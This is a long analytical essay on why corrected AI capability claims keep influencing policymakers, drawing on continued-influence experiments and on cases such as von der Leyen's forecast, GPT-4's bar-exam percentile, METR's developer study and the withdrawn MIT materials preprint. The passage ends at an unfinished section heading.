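# Why Mistaken AI Capability Claims Persist Among Policymakers After Correction, and What Corrects Them

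## What continued influence is and how it is measured

A person can remember a correction, accept it, and still reason from the claim it corrected. Psychologists call this continued influence and have studied it since the late 1980s, mostly by giving people short invented news reports, correcting one detail, and then asking them what happened and why.

The effect matters for AI policy because politicians and officials rely on capability claims, meaning statements about what an AI system can do, or will be able to do by a given date. Some of these claims are wrong from the start, and others become wrong later. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people who hear a correction revise every conclusion they drew from the original claim, so issuing a correction may not be enough.

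### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment goes back to Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, ran a modified version with 64 undergraduates at the University of Michigan.

Each student got a booklet of thirteen short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire, one message to a page, with instructions not to turn back. In two of the three groups, the fifth message reported that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message from a police investigator corrected this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read the correction immediately, as message 6, and the other read it as message 12. The control group's booklet never mentioned paint or gas and described the closet as empty from the start.

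The students then wrote a summary of what they had read, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages and ten for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two questions, after these, asked whether the student had noticed any correction or contradiction. A coder who didn't know each student's group sorted the answers to the inference questions. The measure of continued influence was the number of times students mentioned the paint and gas cylinders, in the summary or the questionnaire, without adding that they weren't there.

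Students who read the late correction made 2.7 such references on average, those who read the immediate correction made 3.5, and the control group made 1.0. All of the late-correction group and 90.9% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and excluding the few who didn't recall it did not change the pattern of inferences. The difference between the two corrected groups was not statistically reliable, so the result doesn't show that correcting sooner helped. That is a little surprising, since the immediate group had almost no time to draw inferences from the false detail before it was corrected.

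Students in the control group, who had read that the closet was empty, still averaged one reference to paint or gas, presumably because a fire with explosions and toxic fumes suggests such materials. Without a control group, an experimenter would count guesses like these as continued influence.

The two most quoted figures from this literature are very different. In the 1988 experiment, about 30% of participants went on relying on the corrected claim, and 97% of those people correctly recalled the correction. In Johnson and Seifert's better-known 1994 paper, over 90% of participants mentioned the volatile materials at least once. Much of this gap may come from the scoring, because a single mention is a lenient threshold when someone is answering a long list of open questions about a fire. The 97% figure is more informative because it rules out the explanation that people had simply forgotten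 the correction.

The result replicates, but the effect is smaller. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) translated the 1994 materials into French and ran them online with 44 people. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible explanations instead of writing an answer. People who had read the false detail and its correction gave that detail 21.7 points out of 60, against 15.8 in the control group. Spreading the points evenly would give 15, so the control group was close to indifferent. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.69, less than half of the 1.52 in the original, and with so few participants the confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.29.

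### Memory, belief, inference and decision

The fire experiment works because it measures separately whether people remember the correction and whether they still use the claim. Studies can also measure what people say they believe and what they go on to do. These four measures can give different results, and much of the confusion about whether a correction worked comes from mixing them up.

In an invented case, a developer announces that its AI system has passed a professional licensing exam, and a legislator's adviser reads about it. The developer later withdraws the result because the exam questions had been in the system's training data. The table shows the adviser's position beside the questions experimenters have asked. The belief question comes from *Did he or didn't he?*, in which Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) told people about the behaviour of a fictitious man called John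 and then retracted one damaging item.

| Measure | In an experiment | For the exam result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the correction | What was the point of the investigator's second message? | Does the adviser know that the developer withdrew the result? |
| Stated belief | How likely is it that John was having an affair? | Does the adviser think the system passed? |
| Inferences | What could have caused the explosions? | Which professions does the adviser expect AI to affect first, and why? |
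| Decisions | No counterpart in the fire experiment | Does the adviser recommend money for retraining that profession? |

People can report that a correction was made without having its content ready to use. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran several versions of the fire story online. Most participants could recall the correction. Yet in one version, on a multiple-choice question about what had been in the closet before the fire, only 23% of those who had read a plain correction chose the right answer, that it was empty.

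The step from inference to belief is more contested. A person who mentions gas cylinders may believe they were there, or the cylinders may just be the first thing that comes to mind. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this with a control group that read about the paint and gas only in the correction ("a closet reportedly containing..."). That group referred to the paint and gas about as often as people who had read the claim first and the correction afterwards. On the face of it, much of what the experiment measures could be how easily an idea comes to mind rather than lingering belief.

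Laurent and colleagues object that the same result could mean the correction had worked completely, leaving only the mentions that anyone would make. Their objection fits the results from closed questions better than those from open questions. On closed questions, both groups who had read a correction scored well below people who had read the claim uncorrected, as expected if the correction worked. On open questions, all three groups scored about the same, which makes it hard to call the correction successful. The disagreement seems unresolved. If a policymaker mentions an old claim in an interview, that is therefore weak evidence that they still believe it.

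Newer studies of continued influence don't always measure the same thing. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died, and scored continued influence as agreement with statements that fitted the retracted cause. In this line of work, the statements include both the claim itself (a company dumped the chemicals) and things that follow from it (the company should take responsibility), so a single score combines belief in the claim with inferences from it. The researchers mainly wanted to know why the effect occurs, in particular whether people fail to revise their picture of the event or fail to retrieve the correction when they need it.

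There is less evidence about how misinformation affects decisions than about how it affects beliefs. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, describes the effects of misinformation on beliefs as typically very large, on attitudes as modest and on intentions as small on average. It notes that few studies measure real behaviour directly. These are mostly effects of meeting misinformation, so they may not match the effects that remain after a correction. They are still a reason not to assume that an adviser who still reasons from the exam result will also spend public money because of it. Public decisions also pass through colleagues, budgets and lawyers, which could dilute one person's mistake or put it into a document that remains after that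 person leaves.

### Corrections, retractions and backfire

A correction is any statement that an earlier claim is false, unsupported or outdated. A retraction is a correction in which the author, publisher or host institution withdraws the claim or the study behind it. The developer's withdrawal of its exam result is a retraction, whereas a rival laboratory's report that it could not reproduce the result would be only a correction. Psychologists often use "retraction" for both, which does no harm in experiments like the closet story. The distinction matters more in policy, where a critic's rebuttal and an author's withdrawal carry different weight.

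Debunking corrects a claim after people have encountered it, while prebunking warns them about a misleading claim or technique beforehand. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested a form of prebunking. Participants who learned about continued influence before reading the story relied on the retracted detail less, but still relied on it somewhat.

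Backfire occurs when a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. People sometimes confuse it with continued influence. According to the handbook chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a correction subject to continued influence partly works, while one that backfires makes matters worse. Fear of backfire can be a sensible reason not to correct a claim, but someone who expects only continued influence should correct it, and do so more effectively. Van der Linden and colleagues call backfire fairly rare.

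The same chapter distinguishes false information from false belief, because people can form a false belief from true information alone. An adviser might read an accurate report that an AI system passed an exam and wrongly conclude that it can do the job. A fact-check of the report would find no false claim to withdraw.

"Policymaker" covers elected politicians and the officials and advisers who prepare or make public decisions. These groups differ in training, incentives and how publicly they have committed to a position, so a finding about members of parliament may not hold for civil servants.

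### Why an AI claim is unlike the closet

The closet was empty before the fire, and later events can't change that, so the experimenter can count every reference to gas cylinders as an error. Whether a claim about AI capabilities is correct can change over time.

Suppose a company announces in March that its system can do a certain piece of legal work unaided. This is an overstated claim, meaning that it rates AI's ability higher than the evidence at the time supports. A researcher publishes a sound correction, but by October a newer system can do the work. The correction is now an outdated claim, meaning that it was well supported when the researcher made it but no longer is, because AI systems have changed. A legislator who ignored the correction now has a more accurate belief than one who fully accepted it. Counting references to the original claim, which is all the fire experiment does,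 would wrongly rate the first legislator as the more misinformed.

Many capability claims are also forecasts. Nobody can show in 2026 that a prediction about 2030 is false, but a correction can show that the forecast rests on bad data or that its author has dropped it. A minister can accept either point and still plan for the possibility that the forecast comes true, and that may be prudence rather than a failure to update.

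Mistaken claims can also understate what AI can do. An understated claim puts AI's ability lower than the evidence at the time supported, as when an official dismisses a capability that systems already have. In the warehouse story, the only possible mistake is believing in paint that wasn't there, so an intervention that made readers more doubtful in general would look like a success. Applied to AI, the same intervention would reduce reliance on overstated claims but make people more likely to dismiss correct warnings. A better target is discrimination, the ability to tell well-supported claims from poorly supported ones.

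Even in the laboratory, whether continued reliance on a claim is a mistake depends on how good the correction was. In a doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai (2018) argues that calling continued influence a bias presupposes that readers ought to prefer the correction. Sometimes they have reason not to. In most of the stories used in experiments, the same source issues both the claim and the correction, so readers learn mainly that the source contradicts itself. And because the stories are fictional, there are no facts to show which version is true. The problem is worse with AI, because a correction may come from a company defending a product or a campaigner promoting a cause.

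### How far the evidence reaches

Most continued-influence studies have tested university students or members of the public. Connor Desai reviewed the studies that compared corrected with uncorrected claims and found that they used a few invented scenarios, often the warehouse fire. The corrections, some of which came with additions such as an alternative explanation, reduced references to the claim by between 4% and about 90%. In her own experiments, continued influence appeared in some scenarios but not others, and she concluded that it is "a tenuous claim" based on an unrepresentative set of stories.

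That verdict now looks somewhat too harsh for stories about events. The French replication came later, as did the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which found the effect with newly written news stories. The verdict looks about right for other material. When Mickelberg and colleagues retracted damaging statements about someone called John, continued influence appeared in only one of three experiments. In the other two, people discounted the retracted statement entirely. A corrected capability claim might keep its influence, like the cause of a fire, if a policymaker has used it to explain much else, or lose it, like a stray fact about a stranger, if little else depends on it. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow similarly found in 1988 that people could drop a corrected detail that wasn't central to the story.

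None of these experiments tested policymakers on a claim about AI, and most of the experiments that do sample politicians or officials concern other subjects. Applying the research to AI policy therefore takes two inferences, one from students and the public to policymakers, and one from claims about closets and crashes to claims about a technology that keeps changing. It isn't obvious whether these inferences would overstate or understate how much a corrected claim still influences policymakers. Policymakers might be easier to correct than the Michigan students because they have staff and a professional reason to get things right. But they might also be harder to correct, because they may have a stake in a claim they have made speeches about, and may go on using it for years. The students had no stake in the closet story and answered their questions within the hour.

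## Deciding what was wrong with the claim and whether the correction still holds

It makes sense to check what was wrong with a corrected claim about AI before asking why a minister still believes it. The claim or the correction may have been wrong from the start or become outdated as newer systems appeared, so the minister is sometimes right.

### Four steps and five outcomes

The sorting takes four steps:

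1. Write the claim as a statement that a test could show to be false, with a date and, where possible, a named system. Keep the speaker's exact words beside it.
2. Name the evidence the speaker had at the time. "Experts expect" is too vague. Which experts, and what had they measured?
3. Write down what the correction showed. Showing that someone invented a result is different from showing that nobody offered one.
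4. Check the claim and the correction against the systems available today, and keep the answer separate from the verdict on the original evidence.

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) offers a usable checklist for the second step. The paper defines AI hype as claims and descriptions without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Research counts as empirical support only if it is properly designed and reproducible, the result holds outside the original experiment, and the wording matches what the researchers measured. For instance, a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't justify the phrase "language understanding".

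Thais was mainly worried about people overestimating AI, but the same conditions apply to claims that AI can't do something. They work less well for forecasts. No experiment can demonstrate next year's capabilities, so on a strict reading every forecast is hype. It seems fairer to ask whether any measured trend or worked-out argument supports the forecast's date.

A disputed claim can come out in five ways:

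- The evidence was false. The study or data behind the claim don't hold up, as with the withdrawn MIT study of AI in materials research that, according to Science|Business, the EU's research commissioner appears to have cited.
- The result was real but people overgeneralised it. A system did what its developer reported, on one test or for one group of users, and the claim covers much more.
- The forecast had no support. Someone gave a date, and nothing they can point to leads to that date.
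- The claim was too low. Evidence available at the time already showed that AI could do more.
- The correction is outdated. It was sound when its author made it, and newer systems have overtaken it.

An outdated correction doesn't mean the original speaker was justified in making the claim. A forecast that had no support in 2025 but looks accurate in 2026 needs a separate verdict for each date.

### Von der Leyen's "next year"

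On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said the EU had fixed 90% of its spending in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and had kept less than 4% for adjustments. She used AI as one example of how fast such plans go out of date. At the time of the budget talks, she said, "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She then added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

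She had used a more careful version three months earlier in Paris. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) reads, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." The forecast date barely moved between February and May, but "some" became "we", which turned a report of other people's opinions into the Commission's own expectation.

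The claim is hard to test because "approach human reasoning" has no threshold. Read narrowly, it means that by the end of 2026 an AI system would do about as well as human specialists on some problems that take hard reasoning. It could also mean that a system would come close to people on nearly everything they reason about, including practical matters and unfamiliar situations. A single impressive result could settle the narrow version but not the broad one.

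Press coverage then changed the wording. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised the claim as AI reaching human-level reasoning, which is a stronger claim than approaching it. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, went further, because superintelligence means AI that surpasses people and von der Leyen hadn't mentioned it in the speech. Testing that headline would therefore mean testing a claim she didn't make.

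#### What the Commission had to go on

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request asking what the statement was based on. According to the best-known account of the answer, which the scientists later repeated in their letter, the Commission had relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

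"Three tech CEOs" doesn't fully describe the Commission's evidence. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to reply and named four people. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. The Commission also referred to its staff's professional knowledge and to the scientific literature. The critics' complaint still holds, because three of the four people named had an obvious financial interest in high expectations of AI.

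It is also unclear when the Commission compiled the list. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the ICCL's allegation that ChatGPT generated at least one link in the disclosure, and the Commission's reply that its staff use AI under human oversight. The linked page could be accurate even if ChatGPT supplied the link, but officials may have looked for sources only after the speech. If they did, the list is weak evidence of why anyone wrote the sentence.

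#### The letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to retract the statement, examine AI companies' marketing claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatories. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes its core argument, that the executives had made "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories feared for the EU's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. They also thought such language makes it harder for Commission staff to judge vendors' claims while the Commission has to regulate those vendors.

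A week later, two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), went further in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. They pointed to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They wanted policymakers to stop using such terms altogether. Someone could easily reject that demand and still agree that the Commission should provide evidence for the one sentence originally challenged.

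The Commission replied but did not retract the claim. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, but saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should cover several scenarios.

This claim is weaker than the one in the speech and much easier to defend. The reply denies a forecast of human-level AI, which von der Leyen hadn't quite made, but doesn't address her forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Someone who knew both statements couldn't tell whether the Commission still expected that to happen.

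#### Was there support for the statement in May 2025?

Part of the claim had support. *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, collected much of the evidence available in early 2025. One of OpenAI's models had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI sceptic François Chollet had designed to resist memorisation, while people scored 64.2%. In a study of diagnosis from case reports, doctors working alone got 74% right and an AI system working alone got 90%. Anyone who read this in May 2025 could reasonably have thought 2050 was far too late a date.

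Her defenders can add that the heads of AI companies see systems before the public does, so their opinions reflect information that outside scientists lack. Bengio, an academic, gave the list some balance. The forecast also mattered less to the speech than its critics implied. Von der Leyen argued that nobody could know where technology would be by the end of the next budget. It is a bit odd to support that point with a confident prediction, but a flexible budget would be a sensible response to the uncertainty whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026 or in 2040.

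The critics object to the date. No evidence in the think tank's primer points to 2026 in particular, and the published accounts of the disclosure contain no measured trend that reaches human reasoning in that year. Thais noted in 2024 that AI researchers disagreed widely about when human-level systems would arrive, and the phrase "we expect" hid that disagreement. Executives' track records were also a reason for caution. Thais quotes Huang as saying of self-driving cars in 2017, "we can realize this vision right now".

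On balance, the critics were right about the May 2025 statement. There was good support for "much sooner than 2050" but not for "next year", so the statement belongs with forecasts that had no support. However, the signatories showed less than some of the coverage suggested. They showed that the Commission had taken the date largely from interested parties, but not that the date was wrong, which nobody could have shown in November 2025.

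#### How does it look in December 2026?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science since 2002, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The result implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximations is NP-hard, which in practice means no efficient method can achieve it. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

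On the narrow reading, this shows that von der Leyen was right. In 2026 an AI system proved a result that human specialists had tried and failed to prove for more than twenty years, so "approach" now seems too weak a word. The proof is also hard to dismiss as a benchmark score, since there was no known answer for the model to memorise.

A critic can reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a system on such problems far more easily than on the judgement of a nurse or a diplomat, and von der Leyen said "human reasoning" without restriction. That is a fair objection to the broad reading of her claim, but a less convincing defence of the letter as people summarised it. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent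 human-level reasoning. A reader who concluded from this that AI was nowhere near human reasoning, and still thinks so, is now badly wrong about mathematics.

The letter's complaint that the Commission had repeated a date without independent evidence still holds, because a speechwriter in 2025 could not have relied on anything that happened in 2026. But the letter is outdated as guidance on what AI can do.

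Von der Leyen still relies on the same kind of source. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she told the European Parliament on 16 September 2026 that the heads of the leading AI companies wanted a slowdown. She said that if the developers thought so, "then we should be too". *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (Euronews, 2026) adds that she promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other countries.

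The complaint about marketing has less force here, since a company that asks to slow down is not obviously advertising. But the companies still have a stake in the outcome. Amodei's essay, from which she took the phrase "pace the frontier", also asked for an exemption from US antitrust law so that laboratories could coordinate, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite side. Whatever the merits of a slowdown, the second step raises the same question as it did in 2025, namely what the executives had measured.

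### GPT-5 and the inference that progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users found it disappointing, and some commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. A testable version of this claim is that the best systems of mid-2025 were little or no better at hard tasks than those from a few months earlier.

The evidence for this claim was mostly GPT-5's reception, which depended on how the model compared with people's expectations. People compared GPT-5 with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released two strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, since GPT-4, so much of the improvement was already familiar. People who used chatbots for everyday questions also had fewer chances to notice better reasoning than a scientist with a hard problem did.

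Direct measurements showed continued progress. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate was about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, compared with roughly an hour and a half for o3, released in April. In July, before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI with an experimental model it had not released. The claim that progress had stalled therefore understated AI capabilities on the evidence available in August 2025, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fourteen months later makes the error more obvious.

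People usually connect this claim with the policymaker David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Two days after the launch, he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that those narratives had predicted one leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised.

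But Sacks's claim was about the shape of progress, and in the same post he praised the strong improvement in quality and price. It would be wrong to list him among those who thought AI had hit a wall.

Sacks's actual claim has a different weakness, which is that he used good evidence about the present to dismiss a forecast about the future, so his conclusion is another forecast without support. AI 2027, the best-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, placed it in 2027, so the lack of rapid self-improvement in August 2025 couldn't refute the scenario.

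The later record is mixed. As Sacks expected, no company has left the rest far behind. But by September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in backing a slower pace. Von der Leyen was also talking about "self-recursive models", by which she seems to have meant AI that helps to build better AI. Sacks had treated that mechanism as discredited, but serious people were worrying about it.

The newsletter Transformer warned at the time that the botched launch could leave people like Sacks with a false sense of security, and it may have. Sacks's post shows what he argued that week, but not that GPT-5 changed his mind or that a better launch would have altered any decision.

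### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI reported at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Eric Martínez re-examined the figure in "Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance" (2024). The 90th percentile came from a comparison with February test takers, many of whom had failed the exam the previous July. GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile when compared with July test takers. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among people who had passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

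GPT-4's answers were the same throughout, and only the comparison group changed. OpenAI and others therefore overstated a real result, and people overstated it further when they took an exam score as a sign that the system could practise law. The Centre for Future Generations also relays a more serious charge from the book *AI Snake Oil*, that GPT-4 had probably seen the questions in training. If it had, the case would be closer to one of false evidence, but the re-scoring doesn't depend on whether the charge is true.

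The think tank's primer gives the 90th-percentile figure along with sceptics' objection that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, but it leaves out the re-scoring, which Martínez had already published. So even a sceptical argument can keep a wrong number in circulation. The primer was written for policymakers and their staff, so the figure was available to them, but no policymaker appears to be on record as having based a decision on it.

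### METR and the developers whom AI slowed down

In early 2025 most people assumed that AI tools made programmers faster. The correction came from a METR experiment with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, and those tasks took them 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so the study is also a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

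METR said the finding might not apply to other developers, other projects or later tools, so the summary "AI slows programmers down" was an overgeneralisation from the start.

Later evidence suggested that the finding was becoming outdated. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and described it in February 2026. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because a growing share of developers didn't want to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The experiment therefore probably missed some of the largest gains. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, and began redesigning the study.

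The original study remains good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it is outdated as a correction of someone who says today that AI speeds up experienced programmers. People arguing about AI shared it widely, though again no policymaker appears to be on record as having based a decision on it.

### Which corrections go out of date

Some corrections are about an event. Martínez showed how OpenAI arrived at a percentile, and the ICCL found out whom the Commission had cited. Better AI can't change either finding. Other corrections are about what AI can do. Because capabilities have mostly grown so far, a correction saying that AI can't do something tends to become false before long, though a true claim that it can do something usually stays true.

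Even careful critics can rely on outdated evidence. Thais, whose paper supplies the checklist above, describes self-driving cars as perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology and says, citing a 2019 source, that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads. In August 2024, the month the paper appeared, the robotaxi company Waymo was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week in American cities. The criticism that Musk and Huang promised too much too early still holds, but the description of the technology was already out of date when the paper was published.

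Thais also cited language models' poor results on ConceptARC, puzzles in the same style as Chollet's, as a sign of weak reasoning. The ARC-AGI score in the think tank's primer came only months later. The two tests aren't identical, so the later score doesn't refute the earlier results, but a policymaker who had treated those results as a lasting fact about AI would soon have been misled.

A fact-checker who collects refutations of AI claims and never revisits them will therefore end up with a collection that understates AI's ability, even if every entry was accurate when written. If each correction included a date and named the system ("in early 2025, with these tools"), fact-checkers could see which entries to recheck. Some findings could also carry an expiry date. As of December 2026, the claims above stand as follows.

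| Claim | Date | Correction | Type of error | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will approach human reasoning "next year" (von der Leyen) | May 2025 | Scientists' letter, November 2025 | Forecast without support | Borne out in mathematics, disputable for reasoning in general. The complaint about evidence holds, but the letter is outdated as a guide to capability |
| AI progress has stalled (commentators on GPT-5) | August 2025 | METR's measurement of GPT-5, August 2025, and later results | Claim too low | Wrong |
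| "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Sacks) | August 2025 | None that settles it | Forecast without support | Open. Leading companies remain close together, but worry about self-improving AI has grown |
| GPT-4 scores in the top 10% on the bar exam (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Martínez's re-scoring, 2024 | Real result, overgeneralised | The re-scoring holds for GPT-4 and says nothing about current systems |
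| AI tools speed up experienced developers (common assumption) | Early 2025 | METR's experiment, July 2025 | Real result for some work, overgeneralised | Correction outdated. METR thinks a speed-up likely, but its size is uncertain |

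## Tracing a withdrawn claim through speeches and official documents

An institution can keep using a withdrawn claim without anyone there rejecting the correction, because the person drafting a speech may never have heard of it. The term "continued influence" doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to people who received the correction. At first there is no belief to argue against, so the work is to find the documents that contain the claim and ask their owners to change them.

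### A preprint and its first official users

The best-documented AI example began with a preprint, a paper that no journal had yet reviewed. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US firm that had introduced an AI tool for discovering new materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists using the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. He also reported that top researchers nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

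Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a second-year PhD student in economics at MIT when he posted the paper in late 2024, and it quickly became well known. According to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited it, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and two official documents used it.

The first was the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress dated 27 March. It summarised three studies, including the MIT study, and gave the 44% figure along with "a similar increase in patent filings". It focused mainly on who benefits from AI. Less experienced workers gained most in the other two studies, of software developers and customer-service agents, while in the MIT study the scientists who were already strongest gained most.

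Five days later, the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) made a similar point at a conference in Frankfurt. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) said that newer studies of complex work found high performers benefiting disproportionately, and cited the preprint in a footnote. She didn't use the 44% or 39% figures. She also cited separate studies of entrepreneurs and investors, so her argument that AI could widen inequality at work would still have support without the preprint, though somewhat less.

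Neither body could easily have known that the study was in doubt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, had taken their concerns about it to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. Both bodies used the study while MIT was investigating it. Confidentiality protects a student whom a review may clear, but here it also left other people free to build on the paper.

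MIT announced the outcome on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), declaring that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It cited student privacy law and gave no reasons, which made the retraction weak. The author had not withdrawn the preprint as MIT had told him to, so the university asked the preprint server arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also contacted the journal that was considering the paper. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science. However, the announcement doesn't mention any attempt to contact the official bodies that had used the paper.

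### Which documents changed

The Congressional Research Service amended its briefing within four days of MIT's announcement. The new version bears the date of the announcement, but its digital signature is dated 20 May. The analyst removed the study, rewrote the overview to cover two studies instead of three, and added a closing note that names the paper and quotes the advice not to rely on it.

The May version still draws a conclusion that depended on the removed study. The March overview said that the studies disagreed about who gains from AI, and that this disagreement showed how much was still unknown about which workers AI would affect most. The two studies left in the May version agree, yet the overview still says that they show how much is unknown. That may well be true for other reasons, but removing the study also removed the disagreement that the conclusion was based on. The closing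 note doesn't mention what the March version had claimed, so a congressional aide who remembered "44% more materials" but not the title of the paper could read the new version without realising that the figure had been removed.

Copies are a further problem. The archive EveryCRSReport still holds the March file, and anyone who saved it in March has it too.

A July 2026 copy of the ECB's page for Lagarde's speech, made fourteen months after MIT's announcement, still has the footnote and no correction. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, had republished the speech on its website on 7 April 2025, so a change by the ECB would not automatically reach that version. A dated note beside the footnote would warn readers and leave her words unchanged. A central bank could fairly object to rewriting the speech itself, because it is a historical record.

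### "Almost 40%"

On 25 September 2025, more than four months after MIT's announcement, EU research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said in a speech that "in materials science, AI could drive patent filings up by almost 40%". BTA's *AI Must Serve Society, Says EU Commissioner Zaharieva* (2025) reports that she spoke that day at a forum in the European Parliament, but doesn't mention the figure. Science|Business, a research policy news service, noticed the figure and asked the Commission where it came from.

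The spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that other studies, including a recent one in *Nature*, pointed to "a similar scale of potential impact". Science|Business found that the *Nature* piece was a feature article with nothing specific about AI's effect on patents. Several of the materials scientists it quoted were rather sceptical of big technology companies' claims to have sped up the discovery of useful materials.

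The link between the speech and the MIT study is therefore an inference, though a strong one, and the Commission did not deny it. The figure matches the preprint's 39%, the subject is the same, and none of the materials scientists whom Science|Business asked could suggest another source. One of them, Anthony Cheetham of the University of California, Santa Barbara, knew of no research that had measured AI's effect on materials patents. The speechwriter could still have taken the number from a consultant's slide or an unpublished estimate, and only the Commission could confirm the source.

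The speechwriter probably didn't get "almost 40%" from the two earlier official documents. Lagarde gave no figure for patents, and the briefing for Congress described the rise only as similar to 44%, which nobody would round to "almost 40%". The 39% figure is in the preprint's abstract, which other websites had copied. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, an entry in an online digest of research, still displayed the abstract in March 2026. If the speechwriter worked from the abstract or from something that quoted it, even perfect amendments to the Washington and Frankfurt documents would not have kept the number out of the speech.

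Zaharieva's version would have been overstated even if the data had been sound, because Toner-Rodgers reported a result for one company's laboratory and Zaharieva applied it to a whole field. The word "could" softens the claim a little, but listeners would still remember the number.

Before Science|Business called, quite possibly nobody at the Commission had connected the figure with MIT's announcement. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for what happened after the call. The spokesperson kept the claim and offered a different source for it, which is a common way for a figure to stay in use after its original evidence is withdrawn. The speech was still on the Commission's website, unchanged, when Science|Business published its article in October 2025. It is unclear whether anyone has amended it since.

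The Commission had set aside nearly €100 million for AI-in-science projects in 2026 and 2027, but there is no evidence that the 40% figure influenced that sum. The withdrawal also does not show that AI is useless in materials research. Johannes Margraf, who works on machine learning in chemistry at the University of Bayreuth, thought the withdrawn study was the likely source of the figure, but he also said there were clear examples of machine learning changing the field for the better.

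### How often withdrawn research stays in use

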